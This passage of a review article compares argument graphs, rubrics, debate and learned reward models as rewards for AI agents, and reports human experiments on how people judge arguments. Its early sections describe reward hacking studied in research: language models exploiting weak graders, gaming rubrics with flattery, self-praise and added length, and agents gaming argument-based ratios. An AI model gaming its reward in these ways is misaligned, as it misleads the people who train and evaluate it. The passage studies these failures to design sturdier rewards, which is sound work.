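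Agents can also exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong grader, and had three stronger models check the results. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields and did not rise.

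A better grader cannot fix an incomplete rubric. When a model was trained with the strong medical grader, three judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The judges were also language models, so their preferences without the rubric may be biased too.

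Agents may be able to exploit AJAR's ratio in the same way. Writing the criteria as arguments does not prevent the designer from leaving some out. If the designer lists many pros and few cons, an agent can raise its reward by making more pros hold, even if its behaviour gets worse in unlisted ways.

Some developers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training program ignores a random selection of criteria at every step, so that an agent gains less from a fixed template. To check a past reward, an auditor would then need a record of which criteria counted at that step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the tricks that exploit rubrics, and reports that they are still hard to find in raw training records.

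### What fixed rules for conflicts and exceptions add

A list of criteria usually does not settle what happens when they conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way in a few words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria:

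| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. If the rubric permits both weightings, it does not determine a winner.

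In an argument graph, this conflict would appear as two arguments that attack each other, one for informativeness and one for brevity. An auditor could see that the case is undecided until the designer ranks the two values, and the ranking would then be recorded as the reason for the verdict.

Language models often settle conflicts between criteria without giving a reason. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact result on every criterion, told them to declare a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and forbade majority voting. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the models chose the same winner in 577 cases, and it was always the answer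 that met more criteria.

Switching on reasoning almost eliminated this error, with 2 violations in 9,720 verdicts in a related test. But reasoning cannot supply a priority that nobody stated. On ordinary text with no rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, did not state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A designer can fix this without an argument graph. Pan and colleagues recommend that a short program apply the declared rule to the criterion scores and log any added assumption. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a fixed order in which hard rules come first and the average score on softer principles breaks ties. Between 41% and 42% of the answer pairs tied on the hard rules, and the average score then identified the better answer 58% to 59% of the time, not much better than chance. *RewardAnything* (2025) found that reward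 models followed a set of objectives better when they were given structured rules for applying them.

Argument graphs have a clearer advantage in handling exceptions. Suppose an answer about a persistent cough should recommend seeing a doctor, unless the user has already seen one. That exception doesn't apply if the symptoms have become worse since the visit. A graph needs three arguments to represent this. "Worse since" attacks "already seen a doctor", which attacks "recommend seeing a doctor". If all three apply, the answer should still recommend seeing a doctor.

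A weighted sum handles multiple exceptions awkwardly. Suppose the recommendation earns 3 points and each exception subtracts 3. One exception brings the total to 0, as it should. If the user is also a doctor, a second exception applies and the total falls to −3, so the agent loses points for harmless advice. In the graph, a second exception makes no difference because the first has already defeated the duty.

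A rubric could instead include the exceptions in the criterion itself, but the grader then has to apply a compound condition, which graders often do badly. In 36% of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the grader accepted an answer that met only some of the criterion's parts.

A rule that does not allow trade-offs between criteria leaves many comparisons undecided. In Pan and colleagues' test, it gave no winner in 1,345 of 4,200 comparisons, or 32%, but training still requires a number for each of these. On a set of human ratings, allowing limited trade-offs settled another 2.5% of the comparisons. These additional verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts reached without trade-offs.

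Writing the attacks also takes work. The medical and scientific rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per prompt, so each prompt has about 650 possible attacks between criteria. The 12,519 medical training prompts would have about 8 million in total. A person or a program would have to go through them, although most would be easy to dismiss.

A grader also has to decide which arguments hold in a given text. For language tasks, it would probably be like the graders used with rubrics and make the same errors. Even an accurate grader may not share the views of the person affected. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to people's own scores on each criterion, the result contradicted those people's overall choices in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied the same rule to other raters' average scores, it did so in 28.8%. A person could therefore accept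 the rule completely and still have good grounds to contest the verdict.

### Argumentative reward learning

Two earlier systems tried to combine argumentation with a learned reward. In the first, from 2022, Ward and colleagues used an argument graph to get more out of a small number of human preferences. Their agent had to find its way through a maze 1 unit wide. The arguments were 100 random paths of 20 steps each, and two paths attacked each other if they were more than 0.2 units apart at any step.

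Of the 4,950 possible pairs of paths, 4,115 were in conflict. Because every attack was mutual, the preferred extensions were the largest groups of paths that stayed close together throughout. A person watched pairs of conflicting paths and chose the better path in each. The program ranked one group above another if more of these choices favoured its members, and used this ranking to infer a preference for each conflicting pair. For example, if a person preferred a path to the right over one leading down, the program could infer that the path to the right was also better than a neighbouring path down. This turned 100 human choices into 4,115 training examples for an ordinary reward model.

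| Human choices | Accuracy without the graph | Accuracy with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| 200 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

Accuracy means how often the reward model predicted the preferred path in a separate test set. The graph improved accuracy with 100 choices but not with 200. The trained agents moved through the maze better with the graph in both cases. With 100 choices and no graph, the agent had learned only to go down. But when Ward and colleagues alternated between collecting preferences and retraining, the agent did worse with the graph, which surprised them. They trained each agent only three times, in a single maze.

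The final reward is still the output of a neural network, so the graph makes it no easier to inspect. The attacks record only that two paths differ, not why anyone should prefer one of them. A challenger could show that the program had wrongly inferred a preference, but removing that preference would mean refitting the network.

AJAR took the opposite approach a year later by computing the reward from the accepted arguments. Research on language models has meanwhile moved towards rubrics and towards reward models that write out their reasons.

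### Debate-based reward

In 2024, Sukovic and Radanovic proposed a reward based on debate in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*. They applied it to treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using hospital records of 18,585 patients. Every four hours, the agent used 44 facts about the patient, such as heart rate and age, to choose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

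For each decision, two debating programs argued over whether the agent's treatment was better than that of a baseline agent trained only on medical outcomes. They took turns to reveal three facts each. A judge, which in this system is a neural network and not a program that evaluates a graph, saw only these six facts and scored both treatments. The debate is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent's reward was

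$$r=(1-\lambda)\,r^{e}+\lambda\,r^{d}$$

where $r^e$ is the medical reward, including 15 points for survival and −15 for death. The debate reward $r^d$ is 5 if the judge favours the agent's treatment, −5 if it favours the baseline's and 0 if it scores them equally. The designer chooses $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to set the influence of the debate.

As $\lambda$ rose, the judge favoured the agent's decisions more often, but the agent's estimated medical performance fell somewhat. Even an agent trained only on the debate reward remained competitive with the others. These estimates come from past records rather than from patients the agent treated.

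Sukovic and Radanovic also tested how often the judge identified the clinician's actual treatment when the alternative was random.

| How the six facts were chosen | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| By SHAP, a standard method for explaining a model's output | about 70% |
| By a program arguing for the clinician's treatment | nearly 90% |
| Three by a program trained without an opponent, three by an adversary | 38% |
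| Three by a program trained in debate, three by an adversary | about 85% |

The figure of nearly 90% is less impressive because the program was told which treatment to argue for. The results with an adversary are more informative. When a program trained without an opponent faced one, it chose facts that were easy to counter, and the judge picked the wrong treatment more often than the right one. Training in debate largely prevented this.

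No doctors judged these debates. The experiment assumed that the clinician's treatment was always better, so it does not show whether the six facts would convince a doctor. A reader can see that the judge was given a patient's blood pressure, but not why this favoured one treatment. A doctor who thinks a more important fact is missing could swap it in and run the judge again, which makes the reward for a single decision easier to challenge than an ordinary learned score. But a developer would have to retrain the judge to correct how it judges in general.

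Sukovic and Radanovic suggest that debates about text could use sentences or references as evidence. Lai and colleagues later addressed a related problem without using debate. They rewarded a model for giving sound reasons as well as the right verdict.

### The approaches side by side

| | Hand-written graph | Hybrid | Rubric | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason for a score** | The accepted arguments, which determine the reward | Argumentative reward learning: none. Debate: six facts, but not how the judge weighed them | A result for each criterion, but not always how the grader reached it | None by default; features or written reasons can give a partial one |
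| **Effect of a correction** | Anyone can compute it in advance | Known for one debate; otherwise the developer refits a network | Easy to compute for a changed weight or result, harder to predict for new wording | Usually unknown until the developer refits the network; more predictable for a single feature |
| **Coverage** | Situations whose arguments and facts somebody has listed | Tasks with a measure of similarity or a fixed list of facts | Any request for which a person or program can write criteria | Any answer the network can read |
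| **Cost** | Expert time to write the graph; milliseconds to evaluate it | Human preferences and the training of one or more networks | Writing criteria, plus a grader for every answer | Many human comparisons; cheap to run |
| **Known ways of gaming it** | Seeking out exceptions, hiding or repeating arguments, exploiting errors in the facts | Choosing facts that mislead the judge | Meeting easy criteria, adding content, flattery, self-praise | Length, format, a confident tone, agreement with the user |

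The table compares results from different tasks because no study seems to have trained the same agent on both kinds of reward and then asked auditors to examine them. Ward and colleagues compared two learned reward models, one aided by a graph, but did not test whether people could understand either. The claim that a graph is easier to inspect and contest is therefore based on how the methods work rather than on any measurement.

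The taxi worlds would suit a first experiment. Researchers could train one taxi on Alcaraz's graph and another on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of journeys, with the same mistake planted in both the graph and the reward model, such as an exception that should not exist. They could then measure how often auditors find the mistake and how well auditors predict the effect of correcting it. The task would have to be small enough for someone to write the graph, so the results might not carry over to open-ended language.

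## Building the graph and the value ranking from data

Alcaraz wrote the taxi's argument graphs by hand, which was practical because none had more than four arguments. Larger tasks need more arguments, many more decisions about which ones attack each other and, in a value-based framework (VAF), a ranking of values. Experts can supply all of this, a program can infer parts of it from past decisions or from success at a task, and a language model can propose it. But if a program writes the graph, the accepted arguments may not be reasons that anyone had.

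### Asking experts

Chaput's web page about the research behind AJAR, *argumentation*, lists a tool for drawing argument graphs on screen, argumentation-reward-designer. Thinking of the arguments is harder than drawing them. Alcaraz expects that a manufacturer would have the resources to model its own norms, but that ordinary users would lack the time and expertise and might overlook something critical.

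Experts can save work by writing patterns instead of individual arguments. For their simulated footballers, Gao and Toni used five patterns, such as "mark a keeper if you are the closest taker to that keeper", and two rules about which recommendations conflict. In a game with three takers and four keepers, these produce 39 arguments and 327 mutual conflicts, so an auditor can check seven short statements instead of hundreds of conflicts. This works because every conflict is between incompatible actions. Exceptions to norms follow no such rule. For example, "parking nearby" defeats the exception for taxis only because the police want it to, so someone who knows this has to supply the conflict.

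*ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex, 2023) cites the strategy game FreeCiv, for which 11 experts had each written 400 to 800 rules. Even 400 arguments have 159,600 possible attacks between them.

### Inferring a graph from past decisions

Alcaraz divides the task of modelling a stakeholder into finding the norms and finding their exceptions. Many methods find norms by observing behaviour or analysing text. Observation works poorly for prohibitions that everyone obeys, because there are no violations to learn from.

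To find the exceptions, Alcaraz uses an algorithm called ARIA, which Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc (2025), in *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction*, introduced as a way to justify the decisions of an opaque model. It needs a set of cases that record the facts and whether somebody took a certain decision. It then searches for an attack graph that reproduces those decisions:

1. It turns every possible fact, such as "the luggage space is medium", into an argument. It adds a target argument, which stands for the decision, and a helper argument that can attack only the target. An argument that attacks the helper therefore supports the decision.
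2. It starts with the target alone and creates new candidate graphs by changing one attack at a time.
3. For each case, it keeps the arguments whose facts hold and computes the grounded extension. If the target is in the extension, the graph predicts that the person took the decision.
4. It gives each candidate a score and continues from the one with the lowest score.
5. It stops when a graph reproduces every case, no candidates remain or it reaches a set number of steps.

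For a graph $G$ built from $n$ possible arguments, the score is

$$h(G)=\text{wrong predictions}+\frac{\text{attacks}}{n^2}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors ranks better, and the number of attacks only breaks ties. With 17 arguments, a graph with two errors and nine attacks scores 2.03 and ranks ahead of one with three errors and one attack. ARIA returns the best graph it has found, which may not be the best possible.

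Alcaraz trained ARIA for 100 steps on 70% of each of six standard datasets and tested it on the rest. The baseline was a support vector machine, a common type of classifier that does not produce a graph. The table also includes a variant of ARIA in which arguments can support each other directly.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
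| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| **Average** | **89.5%** | **91.5%** | **91.4%** |

ARIA's higher average comes entirely from the heart disease dataset. On the other five datasets, the support vector machine averages 95.9% accuracy and ARIA 93.9%. That is a modest loss in return for a readable graph, but none of these datasets concerns norms.

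### Two graphs, one set of decisions

Alcaraz also used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. Each case has five attributes. Three compare the numbers of people, children and animals harmed under the two options, and two record whether those saved under each option were crossing legally.

ARIA and the variant with support produced graphs with different structures, and both predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one case, the car can save either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. Both graphs lead to saving the two. ARIA's explanation is that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children is the same either way. The other graph's explanation is only that they were crossing legally, and Alcaraz notes that nothing in that graph can override this. If saving the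 five also meant saving more children, the decision might therefore change with ARIA's graph but not with the other.

A good fit to people's decisions therefore does not identify their reasons. The two graphs fit the same data equally well, but someone who objects to ignoring children would have grounds to challenge only one of them. An auditor who saw only one graph could easily mistake an accident of the search for a principle that people hold.

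Five attributes with three values each allow 243 combinations, so 200 cases leave at least 43 uncovered. A program can run both graphs on all 243 in a few seconds and list the combinations where their verdicts differ. People can then decide those cases, which would show whether either graph matches their views. With 20 such attributes there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, so the program would have to search for disagreements or test a sample.

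Two graphs could also agree on every combination and still contain different arguments. Collecting more decisions would not help distinguish them, so somebody would have to ask people why they decided as they did. *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs* describes another method of learning attack graphs from labelled data and compares its results with decision trees on accuracy and size, neither of which shows whether the arguments are the right ones.

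### Learning a ranking from success

Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020), in *MARLeME*, kept the experts' arguments and learned only the ranking. They extracted rankings from agents that had already learned to play Takeaway, the football game that Gao and Toni used. Whenever one applicable argument recommended the action an agent took and another recommended something else, their program added a point for ranking the first above the second. It then dropped preferences with few points and sorted the arguments by the rest. Where this left the order open, it used a default ranking supplied by the user, so part of an extracted ranking may come from the user.

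The resulting VAFs chose the same action as the three original agents 86%, 68% and 84% of the time. They took an average of 10.71 seconds to win the ball, compared with 9.55 seconds for the original agents. When Otero and colleagues repeated the extraction with their own agents, agreement was 99%, 41% and 97%, so an explanation based on the second taker's VAF would have been wrong more than half the time.

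ORLA avoids this problem by using the VAF itself to play the game. During training, a neural network ranks the 39 arguments by choosing one at a time. Takers then play a match using the ranking, and the network's reward is the negative of the match's length. After training, the takers need only the ranking to play. Otero and colleagues also tested a simpler version that ranks the five values behind the arguments by the average position of each value's arguments. They trained on a 40 by 40 field and tested each method in 1,000 matches on each of three field sizes. The table shows the average number of seconds the takers needed, so lower is better.

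| Takers | 30 × 30 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF with the experts' ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Trained agents without arguments | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| VAFs extracted from those agents | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| ORLA, ranking 39 arguments | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
| ORLA, ranking five values | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |

ORLA ranked the five values as the experts did, except that it put marking the keeper at the smallest angle above marking the closest keeper. The experts gave these two equal weight. ORLA's ranking made the takers about 10% faster on the training field but no faster on the other two, so the learned preference may reflect the size of the training field more than anything general about football.

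A ranking learned this way records what works rather than what anyone values. This hardly matters in football, where the "values" are tactics and the aim is to win the ball, but it would matter in the insulin case. If the score were Hal's survival, the method would favour any ranking that let him take the insulin, whatever people think about property. If the score were a taxi's earnings, a speed limit would probably rank near the bottom.

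The method also cannot provide a missing reward, because it needs a score to learn the ranking. It is more useful for making a policy readable once people have agreed on the score. A designer who wants a ranking of moral values has to ask people for it or infer it from their decisions, and an inferred ranking has the same problem as ARIA's graphs.

### What language models can supply

Language models can propose arguments that no expert has written down. They can also label the attacks between arguments, which is part of argument mining, the extraction of arguments from text. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise whether a text argues for or against a given thesis. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 91.9% of the time on material from debate websites and 78.0% of the time on a second collection,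 where "no argument" was a third option. The models had trouble with implicit criticism, which often matters for attacks, and their answers could change with the wording of the prompt.

Building a whole graph is harder because the program also has to find the arguments in the text. On one dataset, *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports an F1 score for finding links of about 21 out of 100 when the system did everything itself and about 52 when it was given the components of the arguments. F1 combines the share of found links that are correct with the share of correct links that are found.

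Human labels are an uncertain standard too. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three people with expertise in EU politics labelled pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. Their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts disagree this much about whether one argument attacks another, a single graph leaves out disagreements that could change the reward.

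There is little reason to have a language model also compute the extension, because an ordinary program gives the exact answer in milliseconds. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that models did this poorly when prompted with step-by-step instructions and improved somewhat after training on worked solutions. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models only partly reproduced the results of a formal method, and that the length of the debate and the order of the arguments affected their output. Newer models are probably better at this.

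Argumentative language models therefore divide the work. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates the strength of each, and a formula computes the verdict. In one common formula, a claim starts at 0.5 and counts as true if it ends at 0.5 or above. With one supporting argument of strength $s$ and one attacking argument of strength $t$, its final strength is

$$0.5+0.5\,(s-t)$$

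If the model scores the supporting argument at 0.8 and the attacking one at 0.6, the claim's final score is 0.6 and it counts as true. If the model scores the attacking argument at 0.85 instead, the claim's final score is 0.475 and it counts as false. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the verdict depends on the attacking argument's score, which comes from a neural network.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested this approach on 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won.

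| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, an earlier argumentative language model | 65.7% |
| Asking the language model directly | 74.4% |
| Asking a decision model, which scores given options | 77.0% |
| New graph method, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| New graph method, with the claim starting at the decision model's score | 78.4% |

The new method writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. On its own, it did about as well as asking the language model directly. It did better when it started from the decision model's answer, which comes without a stated reason. Where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

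Han and colleagues also used graphs to weigh conflicting evidence from the web. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline suggested that it had, but the article beneath it attributed the hole to vomiting. A model rated the article as more credible, so the article's argument defeated the headline's. Usually, however, the graph rejected nothing. When the system retrieved ten pieces of evidence, the grounded extension contained all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even when the graph did reject something, the accepted arguments did not determine the verdict, because a language model gave the final answer after seeing all the evidence.

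### How much opacity returns

How transparent the rewards are depends largely on when the learned component is used. If a language model proposes arguments for the taxi before training, and people review the graph and keep it fixed during training, the rewards are as easy to trace and challenge as with a hand-written graph. Only the model's reasons for proposing these arguments, and what it left out, remain unclear.

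If a language model instead writes a new graph at every step, a training run of 2 million steps produces 2 million graphs, too many for people to read even if each one is readable. A successful challenge to one graph corrects only that step's reward, and the model may make the same mistake at the next step. To correct the mistake generally, the developer would have to retrain the model or change its instructions, much as with an ordinary reward model, except that each score comes with a list of arguments. A fixed graph only partly solves the problem if a learned classifier decides which arguments apply, because the agent may exploit the classifier's errors.

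Exact checks can catch some faults in a generated graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared a short validation program with a language model used as a reviewer. They planted structural defects, such as duplicate labels and circular support, in copies of 112 human-annotated graphs. The language model found 96% to 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of three attempts. But it flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of the correct graphs its result changed between identical requests. It flagged graphs with exceptions more often, sometimes because it mistook an argument that blocks another for one that supports it. This is a serious weakness for reward graphs, which rely on exceptions. The validation program made none of these errors and took about a millisecond, compared with almost three seconds for the language model.

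Bąba and Chudziak propose running the validation program on every graph, then a solver that flags any graph whose main claim fails. Language models would review only what exact programs cannot decide, and people would settle the remaining doubts. Another easy check is to look for attacks between arguments by the same author, which are more often labelling errors than real self-contradictions. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that 17.75% of the attacks found by prompting a model alone were of this kind. The share fell to 7.17% when the program also used the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

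A graph can pass all these checks and still omit an important argument. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, which may fill some gaps, although models trained on similar text could omit the same arguments. For a reward graph, the developer could ask the people affected to write down their own arguments before they see the model's list. If residents write that stopped taxis block wheelchair users and the model's graph lacks that argument, the developer can add it before training and compute which rewards it changes.

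## Experiments on how people judge arguments

Anyone who has the graph and the ranking can recompute an argument-based reward, but people can inspect it only if they can also follow the reasons behind it. They may think an argument promotes a different value than its label states, or expect the same attacks to lead to a different verdict. Researchers have tested both possibilities, often with students and short invented disputes.

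### The insulin case with students

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) reports four experiments on value-based argumentation frameworks (VAFs). The participants were students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, with no background in logic or argumentation theory. The first experiment gave 64 of them the insulin case, with Martina in place of Hal. They said which values each argument promotes, whether life or property mattered more, which arguments defeated which, and which arguments won the debate.

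| Argument | Bench-Capon's label | Students who chose only that value | Students who accepted the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: Martina may take the insulin to save her life | life | 72% | 59% |
| $B$: She may not, because it is Carla's property | property | 94% | 25% |
| $C$: She may if she replaces it | property | 2% | 67% |
| $D$: She need not replace it if she is too poor | life | 11% | 1% |

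Only one student linked $C$ to property alone, while 38% linked it to life alone and 31% to both.

The students departed even further from the theory on $D$. Nothing attacks $D$ in Bench-Capon's graph, so every audience should accept it, but almost none of the students did. The most common choice of winners, made by 20 students, was $\{A,C\}$. In Bench-Capon's graph, those are the effective arguments for an audience that ranks property first, but none of the 20 ranked property above life.

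The students may have ignored $D$ because nothing in the story indicates that Martina is poor. Bodanza and Freidin suggest deleting $D$ as one way to repair the graph. AJAR would drop $D$ automatically in that situation, and the accepted set under either ranking would then be $\{A,C\}$, the students' favourite answer.

Bodanza and Freidin also used each student's answers about values and defeats to predict which arguments that student would accept. They compared the VAF with Dung's framework and with a model that ignores attacks and predicts that people accept the arguments that promote the value they prefer. The table shows how often each model was right in the first three experiments.

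| Model | First (64 students) | Second (62 students) | Third (56 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Dung's framework | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Values alone | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

The differences in the first experiment are within the margin of error. The second experiment used the same story, but values alone did worse than the VAF. Bodanza and Freidin suspect this was because of a change in the questionnaire, which asked students to rate each value from 1 to 10 instead of comparing the two directly.

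Predicting that every student accepts $A$ and $C$ and rejects $B$ and $D$ would have been more accurate than any of these models. If the percentages count each argument separately, as they appear to, this fixed guess would have been right 75% of the time in the first experiment and about 74% in the second. It could only have been chosen after seeing the results, so it isn't a rival theory, but its accuracy suggests that knowing each student's ranking and defeats added little.

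Participants in the second experiment were also asked whether an important argument was missing. Nineteen students wrote a response, and 11 of them objected to $D$ or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla's life would be in danger if she ran out too, which is close to the argument $F$ that Bench-Capon had added to his own graph. Another suggested phoning Carla. People who think of such arguments are judging a larger graph than the one they were shown, so they may reject a reward that is correct for the smaller one.

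### Arguments that every audience should accept

The third experiment used two arguments about a trial. The first was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows his guilt. The second was that this evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used. Nothing attacks the second argument, so a VAF predicts that every audience accepts it, and that people who rank evidence above legality accept both.

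Most students understood the intended structure, with 70% recognising the attack and only 18% seeing one in the other direction. Even so, 45% accepted only the evidence argument, 27% only the legality argument and 14% both. Of the nine students who ranked evidence higher and labelled the arguments as expected, eight accepted only the evidence argument. Bodanza and Freidin conclude that people still see a conflict when an attack fails, and therefore reject the attacker.

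A designer can partly allow for this by counting only effective arguments, which are those whose attacks all succeed. If evidence ranks higher, only the evidence argument counts, which matches what those eight students chose. If the two arguments are treated as a pro and a con for conviction, the reward under AJAR's ratio changes from 1/2 to 1. But this does not help with students who ranked the values equally. In that case a VAF accepts only the legality argument, while nine of the 14 students chose only the evidence argument.

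The students may also have felt that the two arguments attacked each other, whatever they answered about attacks. When two arguments attack each other, a VAF accepts the one with the preferred value, as did most of the students who preferred evidence. If so, the theory of values could still be right even though the graph was wrong.

In the fourth experiment, 74 students received two versions of a three-argument dispute about a trial. In one, the first argument favoured acquittal and the second conviction, and in the other the conclusions were reversed. In both versions, the third argument was that some of the evidence was illegal. Neither of the other arguments attacked it, but only 39% of the students accepted it in one version and 38% in the other.

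No student chose exactly the set that the VAF predicted, but every predicted set contained two arguments and most students named a single winner, so most could not have matched it. When Bodanza and Freidin counted any choice from the predicted set as a success, the VAF was correct about 35% of the time. Predictions based on values alone were correct about 77% of the time for students who saw the acquittal version first and 64% for the others.

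About a fifth of the students changed how they ranked evidence and legality between the two versions, usually by treating them as equal in one version but not the other. The changes tended to favour the accused. A ranking collected for training may therefore depend on the wording of the question, though the numbers are small.

### Whether a defended argument recovers

Graphs with exceptions rely on *reinstatement*, in which an argument becomes acceptable again once something defeats its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and other places in Dubai. One of their six examples was:

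- $A$: Alex's car battery is not working, so the car will halt.
- $B$: The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- $C$: The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

Average confidence in the conclusion of $A$, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.9 when people saw $A$ alone, 4.0 after they saw $B$ and 5.2 after they saw $C$. The defence therefore restored most of the lost confidence, but not all of it. Under Dung's definitions, $A$ is equally accepted on its own and with all three arguments present.

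In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found the same pattern with a larger sample. Among the 103 people who completed their replication, confidence in $A$ averaged 5.61 when it was shown alone and 5.21 after the defence. They also tested whether confidence stays lower because hearing one objection makes people think of others. If so, showing all three arguments at once might remove the effect, but the average was then 5.12, about the same as before. Describing the general rules behind the arguments beforehand raised confidence at both stages but did not close the gap.

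A *gradual semantics* could represent this loss of confidence by giving each argument a strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one such method, the strength of an argument is

$$s(X)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{Y\text{ attacks }X}s(Y)}$$

With the car arguments, $C$ has strength 1, $B$ has 1/2 and $A$ has 2/3. Suppose $A$ is a pro, $B$ is a con and $C$ is neutral, and AJAR adds strengths instead of counting accepted arguments. The reward is then 4/7, whereas the usual ratio gives 1. Chaput plans to use a gradual semantics in AJAR. But Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that these experiments do not justify such formulas, partly because people may have read the attacks as mutual. For example, a person who believes that the battery is dead could use that belief against $B$.

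A much larger experiment found far less agreement with the theory. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, asked 1,048 people, mostly in the UK, to rate three arguments from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). In the neutral version, the first argument was that it would not rain today, the second that the clouds meant rain, and the third that these were cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. Under the principle of reinstatement, people should rate the first argument above the second and no higher than the third. Only 10.3% to 16.5% did so, depending on the group.

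Without a graph, the average ratings for the three weather arguments were 2.30, 3.16 and 4.14. Petrović and colleagues note that the first argument gave no reason for its claim, which may explain its low rating. The result is also compatible with the earlier experiments, since an argument can recover from an attack and still seem weaker than its attacker. But it suggests that an auditor who reads a list of accepted arguments may be surprised that the more convincing one is missing.

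Drawing the attacks as a graph did not improve these ratings. In an earlier experiment with 96 people, *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* found that a graph helped people follow other principles. Those participants also went through a tutorial and several practice tasks.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two studies in which graphs helped people follow some principles and a short tutorial improved performance on several. When people had only text, drawing the graph themselves also helped. People still struggled with simple reinstatement, and the paper concludes that their idea of defence differs from researchers'. A developer who publishes a reward graph should therefore explain how defence works, but should not assume that readers will then apply it correctly.

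### Cycles and conflicting arguments

People often reach a verdict even when the grounded extension is empty. In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared ordinary reinstatement with *floating reinstatement*, where two defenders attack each other. For example, someone claims that Cody can fly because Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. The replies contradict each other, but both imply that Cody is not a bird.

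People's confidence in the original argument, that Cody cannot escape by flying, recovered as much with two conflicting defenders as with one, whether or not they preferred one of the defenders. This fits sceptical acceptance under preferred extensions, because every preferred extension contains the original argument. A judge that used the grounded extension would accept none of the arguments. If the original argument were a pro, AJAR would return a reward of 1/2, while people's judgments would suggest one closer to 1.

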